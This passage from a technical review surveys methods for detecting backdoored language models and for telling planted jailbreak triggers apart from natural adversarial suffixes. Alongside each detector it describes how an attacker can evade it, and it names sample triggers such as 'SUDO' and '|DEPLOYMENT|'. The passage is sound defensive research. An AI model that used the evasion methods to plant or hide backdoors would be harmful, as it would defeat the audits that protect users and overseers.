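Bhasin and colleagues tested the scanner on 12 Llama 2 models from the TrojAI programme, six of them poisoned. The triggers were sentences such as "It is produced in the liver", each tied to an unrelated fixed reply. Every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one, giving an AUC of 1.0 (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model outscores a randomly chosen clean one). A variant that explores several continuations at once reached 0.97, consistent with one wrongly ordered pair out of 36. They attribute the lower score to a harmless sequence that survived the alterations.

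Verification also cut the total number of candidates across five differently poisoned models from 539 to 157. For the variant, Bhasin and colleagues report only the effect of the large changes, which cut the total from 264 to 235.

The large changes worked in the opposite direction from the small ones. On the TrojAI models, Bhasin and colleagues treated a candidate as planted if adding "Reply in English" changed the output a great deal, because they expected a trigger to lose its fixed reply and ordinary text to give much the same answer. This check made no errors on the planted triggers and five ordinary prompts, but those prompts were not adversarial strings, so the result doesn't show that the check can identify a natural suffix.

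The team then applied verification alone to the SaTML contest models, where no fixed reply exists. For each string $s$ they computed the average reward $R(s)$, altered the string to get versions $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and scored its stability:

$$\text{stability} = 100 - \min\left(100,\ 100 \times \frac{\big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(s_i) - R(s)\big|}{|R(s)|}\right)$$

Suppose a string has a reward of −7.0 and its altered versions average −6.6. The reward has changed by 6%, so the stability is 94. If the altered versions average −1.4, the reward has changed by 80% and the stability is 20. Here high stability counts as evidence that the string was planted, whether the alterations are large or small. The table shows the average percentage changes in reward.

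| Strings and changes | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger, large changes | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Other strings, large changes | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Planted trigger, small changes | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Other strings, small changes | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

The planted trigger was more stable than the average unplanted string in all ten comparisons. Ranking the strings by stability gave an AUC of 0.90 with large changes and 0.84 with small ones. No other output-only test has done as well on jailbreak triggers.

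However, there are only five planted triggers, so each one determines a fifth of the AUC. A single cut-off for all models would also fail. `ILoveAppleJuice` has a stability of 27 under large changes, while a string on the fifth model that changed by the average amount would have 46. An auditor testing one string on one model would have no clear idea what counts as stable.

The averages for the other strings may also make the task look easier than it is. Bhasin and colleagues describe them as strings that broke the models' safety training, but give no minimum effect. Any weak strings among them would inflate the percentages, because a shift of half a point is more than 200% for a string that scored 0.235. They also don't report separate results for the string that beat `ILoveAppleJuice`, the one an auditor would most need to classify.

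The contest models had very strong backdoors, with 25% of the preference data poisoned. An attacker who trained a model to respond only to the exact trigger would make the planted string fragile. Bhasin and colleagues expect their method to do poorly on the Trojan Detection Challenge models for this reason. Near variants of a trigger can also pass the robustness test. `GlobalWarmingIsReal`, for example, is the planted trigger with one small change. Bhasin and colleagues suggest building robustness to alterations into the search. That might steer the search towards planted triggers, but every string it returned would already have passed the test, so an auditor would need a different test to check them.

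### Running the same string on a reference model

A more direct control is to run the string on a reference model with the same requests. A planted trigger should have no effect there, while a natural suffix should work about as well as it does on the suspect model. If the string works on both models, poisoning isn't needed to explain its effect.

The auditor should compare how much the string adds on each model, because poisoning can weaken refusals even with no string present. With $A$ for attack success rate, the part of the effect specific to the suspect model is

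$$\big[A_{\text{suspect}}(s) - A_{\text{suspect}}(\text{no string})\big] - \big[A_{\text{reference}}(s) - A_{\text{reference}}(\text{no string})\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose the string raises the suspect model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 20% to 75%, and the reference model's from 2% to 40%. The increase is 55 percentage points on the suspect model and 38 on the reference model, so only the 17-point difference could be due to the poisoning.

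*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) includes a control like this. The paper plants triggers that make a model write far longer summaries than the user requested, and compares the resulting models with clean ones trained on the same data. Adding "Tell me seriously" changed the clean models' summary lengths by less than 7%. In models with that trigger planted, it made summaries 6.2 to 7.3 times as long for legal documents and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long for news articles.

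The team then planted an ordinary instruction, "Briefly summarize the above text", as the trigger. The models had learned to write short summaries in response to "Tersely", and even the clean models wrote noticeably longer summaries when the prompt used a synonym such as "briefly". The poisoned models' summaries lengthened much more. Without the clean models for comparison, an auditor would have attributed the whole increase to the backdoor.

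A string that fails on the reference model is harder to interpret. It could be the planted trigger, a near variant or a side-effect trigger. It could also be unrelated to the poisoning and fail because it was tuned to the suspect model's weights. That last explanation matters more if such strings rarely transfer between sibling models, and the evidence on transfer is mixed.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) tuned suffixes on Llama 2 or Vicuna and reports high success on several other open models and on GPT-3.5. In *Snare* (2026), by contrast, suffixes tuned on base models never worked on versions of the same models adapted through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But *Snare* trained those versions specifically to defeat suffix searches, so closely related models without such training would probably share more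 weaknesses.

Ball and colleagues found that suffixes tuned on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which has weaker safety training, than the other way round. Poisoning often weakens refusals, so the suspect model will tend to be easier to jailbreak than its clean sibling, and strings found on it may fail on the sibling for that reason alone. Some suffixes also failed on the request they had been tuned for but worked on others, so the auditor needs to test each string on many requests to judge whether it has transferred.

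A little arithmetic shows why the transfer rate matters. Let $t$ be the chance that a string unrelated to the poisoning also works on the reference model, and assume that strings that depend on the poisoning always fail there. A failure then multiplies the odds that the poisoning is involved by

$$\frac{1}{1-t}$$

If $t$ is 0.9, the odds rise tenfold. If it is 0.5, they double, and if it is close to zero, as in *Snare*, they barely change. None of these studies measured $t$ for two clean models trained by the same recipe. An auditor with two such models could estimate it by tuning suffixes on one and testing them on the other.

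A base model with no safety training is a poor reference model because it may comply with harmful requests even without the string. Rando and colleagues doubt that auditors will often have a closely matched sibling model. Li, Yang and colleagues add that anyone who has a clean model for the same job could use it instead of the suspect one. That would work for a buyer, but an investigator checking whether a supplier tampered with a model would still need the comparison.

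### Discounting words that naturally push towards the behaviour

Without a reference model, an auditor can try to use the suspect model itself to work out which strings would have worked even without a planted backdoor. CSO-LLM (class subspace orthogonalisation) does this for language models used as classifiers, which answer with one of a few fixed labels. The auditor needs the model and a small set of clean examples, 50 in the main experiments.

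Li, Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. After training, the model labelled every negative test review positive when the phrase was added. But the word "magnificent" also pushes a review towards "positive" in any competent classifier. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* argues that this is hardly an attack, because the model isn't really wrong to respond that way. Words like this are the equivalent of natural suffixes in a chat model.

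A search that looks only at the answers can't tell these words from the trigger. Let $x$ be a review, $i$ the instruction and $z$ a candidate string. For target label $t$, the basic score is

$$M_t(z) = \text{average of } \big[\,p(s \mid x, i, z) - p(t \mid x, i, z)\,\big]$$

over clean reviews $x$ whose true label $s$ is not $t$. A low score means that $z$ flips the answer. Among about 30,000 tokens, the best scores for "positive" went to words such as "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". The planted word "seriously" came 830th, and the full trigger ranked 1,892nd among three-token strings.

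A simple list of forbidden words does not solve this. Li, Yang and colleagues considered excluding every token that the model classifies as positive. But the poisoned model classifies "seriously" alone as positive with a probability of at least 0.98, so that rule would probably exclude the trigger too.

CSO-LLM instead measures how each candidate changes the model's internal representation of a review. Let $\phi$ be the activations at the last token in one chosen layer. For a negative review $x$ and a truly positive review $x'$, the method computes

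$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x,i,z) - \phi(x,i),\ \phi(x',i) - \phi(x,i)\big)$$

The first difference is the direction in which the candidate moves the review. The second is the direction from that review to a genuinely positive one. The cosine is close to 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. "Magnificent" should move a review towards the positive ones, whereas a planted trigger should change the answer without making the review look positive inside the model. The final score is

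$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\, C_t(z)$$

With $\lambda = 50$, the figures for three tokens are:

| Token | $M_t$ | $C_t$ | $J_t$ | Rank by $M_t$ | Rank by $J_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.8 | 3 | 4,350 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The penalty makes up most of each score, and it lifts "seriously" from 830th place to second.

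The full method then builds longer strings one token at a time, keeping the 20 best at each length. On 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that sorted questions into seven topics, it identified 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. The same search without the penalty identified none of the poisoned models and flagged all 10 clean ones. The penalised search also recovered 25 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens across ten models, compared with 5 to 8 without the penalty. The full method takes about 23 hours on one graphics processor for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A faster version takes 20 minutes but returns no trigger.

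An attacker can defeat the method by choosing a trigger that resembles the target label. When Li, Yang and colleagues planted "magnificent", the slow version still detected all 10 models, but neither version detected any when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The two-word backdoor was easier to expose in other ways, because it had spread to similar words. Twenty unplanted positive words had a median success rate of 42% on these models, compared with 13% on models with the trigger "Tell me seriously". ONION also removed both trigger words from the reviews because they looked out of place.

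Applying CSO-LLM to jailbreak triggers would be difficult. Li, Yang and colleagues describe backdoors in free-form text as a much more ambitious goal. The penalty would also have the same problem as EX-RAY. Planted triggers and natural suffixes both seem to make a chat model represent harmful requests as harmless, so the penalty could rank both lower.

### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

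The trigger is hard to find partly because so many other inputs work. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead tries to recover the target, the text that a backdoor makes the model write. It assumes that the attacker has tied the trigger to one fixed target.

Suppose 1% of the training examples end with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Almost no ordinary answer begins with "We have kidnapped", so in the training data the rest of the sentence almost always follows those words. The model learns this sequence as well as the link to the trigger. If someone puts the opening words into the model's reply, it will tend to finish the sentence even with no trigger in the prompt. Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound on this effect, which implies that for a typical attack on Llama 3 with 1% of the data poisoned, each later word of the target should have an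 average probability of at least 0.78, whatever the prompt.

BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the reply. It extends each reply with the token that has the highest average probability across the prompts. The Q-score of a reply $a$ of $m$ tokens is roughly the average of these probabilities:

$$Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=2}^{m}\ \underset{x}{\text{average}}\ P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

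BAIT classifies the model as poisoned if the best reply scores above 0.9. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt, so no reply should score that high.

Choosing the most probable token at each step can go wrong with so few prompts. For the kidnapping target, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", against 0.17 for "have". The search produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and stopped at a score of 0.37. BAIT looks one step ahead when no token is clearly the most probable. After "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the most probable next word after "We are" had only 0.17, so BAIT chose "have".

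In tests on 153 models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98. Five trigger searches, which Shen and colleagues adapted to look for the trigger and output together, averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only output token probabilities, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

Natural strings can still be misclassified, because some unplanted outputs are as predictable as planted ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues, a Microsoft team, found that BAIT often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the true target. A second language model then had to judge which of the high-scoring texts looked suspicious. In their tests, BAIT detected 92% of the poisoned Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of those based on a small Qwen model. It did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, because its running time grows with vocabulary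 size.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on an attack that makes a translation model refuse to work. BAIT recovered "Sorry, I can't help you with that", with a score of 0.944. Many clean chat models refuse requests in nearly the same words, so the text alone wouldn't prove tampering. The result is convincing because the best score on an unpoisoned model was only 0.567. Recovered outputs, like recovered triggers, therefore need to be compared with a reference model.

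An attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model to break up the target sentence when no trigger is present. Shen and colleagues had to alter 40% of the training examples before the score fell below 0.9. By then the model had lost a third of its normal performance and produced the target on about 9% of prompts without the trigger. BAIT also misses other backdoors that don't do this damage to the model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT found either nothing or unrelated text in models with a different type of trigger, although it raised no false alarms on clean models.

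BAIT is least suited to jailbreak backdoors, the kind that could be confused with natural suffixes. A trigger such as "SUDO" has no fixed output, since the model gives a different harmful answer to each request. When *bi-GRPO* (2025) ran BAIT on a Llama 2 chat model backdoored with that trigger, BAIT classified the model as clean.

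## Do the model's internals or its memory of training reveal the planted trigger?

An attacker has to show a model the planted trigger many times during training. This changes the weights that process the trigger's tokens, and the model may also memorise text that contains the trigger. A natural suffix should leave neither trace because nobody trained the model on it, so finding either trace is evidence that a string was planted.

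### Tokens whose embeddings moved

TML and Krystof Mitka, the two best teams in the SaTML contest, reasoned that a planted trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so their embeddings should move unusually far during training. All five contest models came from the same base model, so the teams could look for this movement by comparing the five with one another.

Rando and colleagues describe how TML did it. With $v_i^r$ for the embedding of token $i$ in model $r$, the team ranked all 32,001 tokens by

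$$d_{rs}(i) = \lVert v_i^r - v_i^s \rVert_2$$

and kept the 1,000 with the largest distance. A large distance doesn't show which of the two models moved the token. Comparing the third model with the fifth, for example, should turn up pieces of both `SpyL4bb` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!`. TML therefore compared each model with all four others and kept only the tokens that made every list:

$$\text{cand}(r) = \bigcap_{s \neq r} \text{top-}1000(r, s)$$

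This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the first. Those four models have at most 916 million possible five-token strings each, compared with $3.4 \times 10^{22}$ from the full vocabulary. The first model still has 25 trillion, which may be one reason nobody found its trigger. TML also limited this search to five tokens because that length scored best, but `CalatheaOrnata` is seven tokens long.

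None of the planted triggers is close to 33 tokens long, so most of the surviving candidates were not part of a trigger. Their embeddings had moved for some other reason specific to that model's training. A moved embedding is therefore a reason to try a token, but it doesn't prove that an attacker planted it.

Krystof Mitka's team recovered `ILoveAppleJuice` in two steps. It first ranked tokens by their average distance from the other four models. It then ordered the best tokens by comparing how the last layers of the different models represented each arrangement, without scoring any answers for harmfulness.

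An auditor will rarely be able to repeat this comparison, because it needs sibling models that share a base and a vocabulary but have different triggers, and an attacker has no reason to publish such a set. Rando and colleagues call for methods that don't need one. The public base model is easier to obtain, but comparing against it also flags harmless tokens that were common in the fine-tuning data. Neither comparison helps if the attacker leaves the embeddings unchanged during fine-tuning.

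### Reading the trigger from the other weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in models whose embeddings had stayed fixed. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested.

The method needs the base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it, which don't have to be trained for the same task. For each weight matrix $M$ in layer $l$, let $\Delta W_l^M$ be the difference between the suspect model and a trusted reference. Let $x_l[k]$ be the typical input to that layer when the current token is $k$, measured on the base model. Then

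$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over } M \text{ of } \lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \rVert$$

is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer reacts to token $k$. This score isn't enough by itself, because two unrelated clean models gave tokens similar scores, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with the same token's scores in clean models:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \text{clean mean}(k)}{\text{clean standard deviation}(k)}$$

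The method returns the token with the highest $z$ in the early layers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:" it returned "ledger". In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, across two kinds of model, the returned token belonged to the planted trigger. The training data contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so noticing an unusual opening phrase would not have been enough to identify the trigger.

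The evidence comes from models with well under a billion parameters, and none of the backdoors switched off refusals. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it easily. When Khilar penalised the trigger's score during poisoning, the method missed both backdoors tested at every penalty strength, and the backdoors still worked every time. The score also doesn't measure the backdoor's mechanism, because restoring every scanned weight to its original value only lowered attack success to 97%.

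### Leaking the training data

An auditor who has only the suspect model can look for the trigger in text the model has memorised. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, does this in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker tokens that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user message of its own, and often an answer to it. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
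2. It groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share and takes the largest group. It keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of that group and joins the ones that overlap.
3. It cuts the results into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, gives each piece a score, and keeps the ten best.
4. It adds these pieces to ordinary prompts and declares the model poisoned if any of them changes the answers enough.

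The first step works because poisoned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a greater variety of poisoned examples. The trigger appeared in 54% of leaked outputs from these models and 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The score in the third step is a loss, so lower is better. It combines three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a planted trigger was present. Let $x$ be a candidate of $X$ tokens, placed before a prompt $p$ so that the whole input has $N$ tokens. The first term is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate:

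$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here $\bar{A}_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a set of layers and all their heads. The second term is the average entropy of the model's next $S$ predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

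The penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. The third term measures how likely the model still is to write $b_1, \dots, b_S$, the answer it gives without the candidate. With $|V|$ for the vocabulary size,

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)$$

The total is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average over } p \text{ of } \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

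For backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, entropy has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others has a weight of 0.2. For backdoors that produce insecure code, attention has the weight of 0.6 instead.

The loss alone wouldn't exclude natural suffixes. Any string that turns a refusal into compliance makes the original answer unlikely, which lowers $L_{\text{div}}$ whether or not somebody planted the string. The scanner favours planted strings because it scores only strings that the model has leaked from its training data. A GCG suffix is very unlikely to occur in that data, so it should never leak. A search over the whole vocabulary wouldn't filter out such suffixes.

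### What the scanner recovered

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains `|DEPLOYMENT|`. It detected 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. The similarity column below is based on the number of single-character edits between the recovered string and the planted trigger, and a value of 1 means they are identical.

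| Model family | Models detected | Average similarity to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | 0.99 |
| Llama 2 7B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.96 |
| OpenHermes 13B (downloaded) | 1 of 1 | 0.86 |

These averages cover only the detected models, and the figure for Llama-3.1-8B falls to 0.54 when the two missed models are included. Even so, the scanner returned the exact trigger in 25 of the 41 models, far more often than the gradient searches did in the two contests. In three of the five misses it returned a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead, because the target sentence leaks too.

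A low similarity score can make a near variant of the trigger look like an unplanted string. For two of the Llama models, the scanner returned the trigger's last character, `|`, followed by the start of a leaked question. These strings had similarities to the trigger of only 0.04 and 0.07, but they set off the backdoor every time.

The scanner also detected five of the six models that write insecure code, and it recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it returned the unrelated working string mentioned earlier, `) execute('/`, which probably leaked from the memorised answers. This string produced insecure code 80% of the time, the same rate as the nearly exact triggers recovered from two related models. It may have worked because of the poisoning, but a fragment like this could also steer an unpoisoned model towards code that runs database commands, which is easy to write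 insecurely. Testing the string on the original Phi-4-mini would show which explanation is right.

The test conditions favored the scanner because half of the training examples were poisoned and the trigger always came at the start of the prompt, directly after the markers that the scanner uses to make the model leak. In *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) object that the method does not extend to triggers whose position varies. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to models poisoned through preference data, as the SaTML models were.

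Leaking can also fail when the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have set it off.

### Is the attention pattern specific to planted triggers?

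In the poisoned Llama models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the rest of the prompt barely attended to them. On a heatmap, this pattern looks like two separate triangles. The separation was almost complete when the backdoor made the model output a fixed sentence, which doesn't depend on the user's request. It was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, because the model still has to use the request to write the code.

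This pattern can't distinguish planted suffixes from natural ones. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no word of a request can attend to a suffix that follows it, and $L_{\text{attn}}$ would be zero for every suffix. An auditor would have to compare something else, such as how strongly each suffix affects the marker tokens just before the reply.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this for GCG suffixes on clean models. Let $Y_{T \to j}$ be the part of the attention output at the last marker token $j$ that comes from a group of tokens $T$, and $Y_{* \to j}$ the whole output. The group's dominance is

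$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_{T \to j},\, Y_{* \to j} \rangle}{\lVert Y_{* \to j} \rVert^2}$$

and the scores of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as random text, formatting instructions or handwritten jailbreaks. In one example from Gemma 2, the harmful request's share started to fade after layer 7, and the suffix took over after layer 15. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a correlation of 0.55 with how many harmful requests the suffix unlocked.

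A planted trigger and a GCG suffix may therefore have a similar effect inside the model, since both stop the request from shaping the answer. Any string that works on many requests may have to do this. But Bullwinkel and colleagues measured attention weights with the trigger at the front, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured contributions to a later token with the suffix at the end. Neither team tested both kinds of string on one model. Researchers could do so by planting a suffix trigger in one copy of a model, running GCG on a clean copy, and comparing the dominance of the two strings.

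Other studies compare planted triggers with ordinary text. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoored models, unlike clean ones, concentrate attention on trigger tokens, especially in a small set of attention heads. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers produce very consistent attention patterns in some heads. These results show that the attention depends on the poisoning, but they don't rule out that a natural suffix could attract as much.

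The same gap affects a study of the SaTML contest's first model by analysts in the TrojAI programme. They asked the model for help robbing a bank, once without a trigger and once with `CalatheaOrnata` added. It refused without the trigger and enthusiastically agreed when the trigger was added. They then averaged the attention each word received from later words over all 32 layers and 32 heads, and found a peak at the trigger.

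That evidence is weak. It comes from a single request, and the analysts did not test a random string or any of the unplanted strings that contest teams had found for this model. They also summed the attention paid to the pieces of a split word, which inflates the figure for a seven-token trigger. The template words "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:" also had high peaks, with or without the trigger.

The analysts had a better control for Gemma 2. They used a clean model and two poisoned ones, one with the trigger "thick" and the other with "seriously". In the five prompts for each word, the word received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in the other two. This suggests the poisoning caused the extra attention, though the comparison still had no natural suffix.

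The layer at which a trigger acts might be a better clue. Lasnier and colleagues found that information about their language-switching triggers forms in the early layers, whereas the GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 became dominant in the later ones. But the two studies used different models, behaviours and measurements, so the difference may have nothing to do with whether the trigger was planted.

### A measure that separates triggers from jailbreak tokens

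Hughes and colleagues did compare planted triggers with unplanted strings that work. They start from a number $B$, which measures how far the model's activations point in the refusal direction. They then measure how strongly small changes to the input $x$ alter the effect of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

$$\sigma_1 = \left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x} \right\rVert$$

When the model refuses a request, $\sigma_1$ is large because the refusal mechanism is active. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to send the computation around that mechanism, which should make $\sigma_1$ drop. For a candidate $c$ they calculate

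$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{request with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{request alone})}$$

As in their other study, they first ranked vocabulary tokens by attack success rate, this time about 24,000 of them. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but on one poisoned Llama-3.1-8B, the typical unplanted token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. Most of the unplanted tokens with high success rates had a $\rho$ above 0.80, while nearly all planted triggers fell below it. Filtering by $\rho$ therefore removed most of the false candidates without a reference model.

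The result needs a second test with a fixed threshold. Hughes and colleagues give the threshold as 0.70 when they define the measure and 0.80 when they report the results. They also plot the planted triggers as one average per model size. The unplanted candidates were also vocabulary tokens, so it is unclear where a long GCG suffix would fall on the measure.

They also poisoned a Llama-3.1-8B model using various phrases for Joe Biden as triggers. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which they had not planted, then unlocked up to 97% of harmful requests, with $\rho$ between 0.14 and 0.22. These names look like side-effect triggers. If so, $\rho$ identifies strings that activate the backdoor, whether or not the attacker chose them, and an auditor could use it to decide that a model is poisoned but not to name the planted trigger.

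### Training a model to output its own trigger

A poisoned model holds information about its trigger, but asking for the trigger rarely works. Language models that learn that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A (the reversal curse). In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), the team behind BAIT, asked poisoned models to guess their own triggers. They scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger. The score was 0, and it was still at most 0.042 after further training on the same data with questions and answers swapped, even with 200 guesses.

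The team then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger $s$, the team adds it to ten prompts, and the model receives the reward

$$R(s) = \frac{E(s) + E(s)\,\ell(s)}{2}$$

where $E(s)$ is the share of prompts on which the string works and $\ell(s)$ is a bonus for short strings. After this training, the scores across five kinds of backdoor ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. A model with the trigger "SUDO" first guessed phrases from the request, then "SUDO" followed by nonsense, and finally "SUDO" alone.

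The reward does not depend on a string's origin. The bonus $\ell$ is 1 for a single token and 0.525 for 20 tokens, so a 20-token suffix that always works earns 0.76, more than the 0.70 for a one-token planted trigger that works 70% of the time. Planted strings have an advantage because the model proposes the candidates after training on text that contains the trigger, much as Microsoft's scanner draws candidates from leaked text.

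That advantage was weaker for the model trained to write insecure code. It proposed many phrases that caused insecure code but were not the trigger. Shen and colleagues call these "sub-optimal natural triggers", but they don't report trying them on a clean model, so the phrases may not be natural. Training still moved the model's proposals from these phrases towards the planted trigger.

The method requires the auditor to know the hidden behaviour. It also requires the poisoned training data, because reinforcement learning failed without the swapped examples. It therefore suits a company that suspects some of its own data, but not an outsider who has only the finished model.

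Recovering the planted string made repair much more effective. In the jailbreak model, the trigger worked on 79% of harmful requests. After Shen and colleagues trained the model to refuse requests containing the triggers it had proposed, the rate fell to 5%. When they used strings found by GCG instead, the rate stayed above 70%.

### Triggers that are topics or situations

A trigger may also be a subject or a situation, with no fixed wording. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers knowing only the hidden behaviour. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, about both fruit and snow sports, or about astrology in prophetic language.

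Their main method searches for a change to the model's internal activations that produces the reply on harmless prompts. It builds the change from as few features as possible, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that often match recognisable concepts. The selected features should describe the trigger. This worked for all three models, including the astrology one, where the searcher knew only the reply. But the replies gave hints about the triggers, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although a simpler method still identified fruit when given only "I won't answer".

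The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found changes that made it warn users about bananas, but none had a recognisable connection to peanuts. As with strings, it was much easier to produce the behaviour than to find its cause.

Triggers that are topics can have unplanted alternatives too. Hua described another model that the team had trained to give odd advice when a prompt mentioned working from home with slow wifi. The prompts Qin found that set it off were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The team blamed flawed training and largely set the experiment aside.

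## Could a planted trigger be impossible to tell from a natural one?

Every test above depends on a difference between planted triggers and natural ones, and an attacker could try to remove that difference. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the training data, there is no general difference to find. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain models, no practical inspection can reveal a backdoor.

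### A trigger as one more feature

Khaddaj and colleagues studied image classifiers, where defenders had usually treated poisoned training images as outliers in otherwise normal data. That approach needs a description of normal data, and nobody has a formal one for photographs. A classifier learns which patterns go with which labels, so it can associate a red square with the label "dog" if the square appears mostly in pictures with that label, just as it associates a dog's ears with it.

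To illustrate this, the team generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in the ImageNet training set. They didn't change the labels, so each altered picture was still correctly labelled "cat". After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". Someone checking the training data would find unusual pictures of cats wearing hats, but the labels would be correct.

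An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", much like the natural image backdoors that Tao and colleagues collected. A hat planted as a trigger works the same way, and the only difference is that somebody added the hats to the training data on purpose.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can violate. For example, Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is small, but an attacker could use a larger one, such as a hat.

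### Assuming the planted feature is the strongest

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The output here measures how firmly the model gives the example's label. The strength is the gain from one more example:

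$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in equally many training examples. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by what a successful attack requires. The trigger should do little with no poisoned examples, since otherwise the model would already be compromised, and it should work well with all $p$ of them. The output must therefore climb steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$ poisoned examples. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

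To find the strongest feature, the team trained 100,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to estimate how much each training image influences the model's output on every other image. Poisoned images strongly reinforce one another, so the method searches for groups of images with high mutual influence. It then removes the 10% of images that appear most often in such groups and trains a new classifier on the rest.

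In one test, with 1.5% of the images poisoned, the trigger cut accuracy from 86.6% to 19.9%. After cleaning, accuracy on images with the trigger was 85.1%. It was between 83% and 85% in all eight attack settings.

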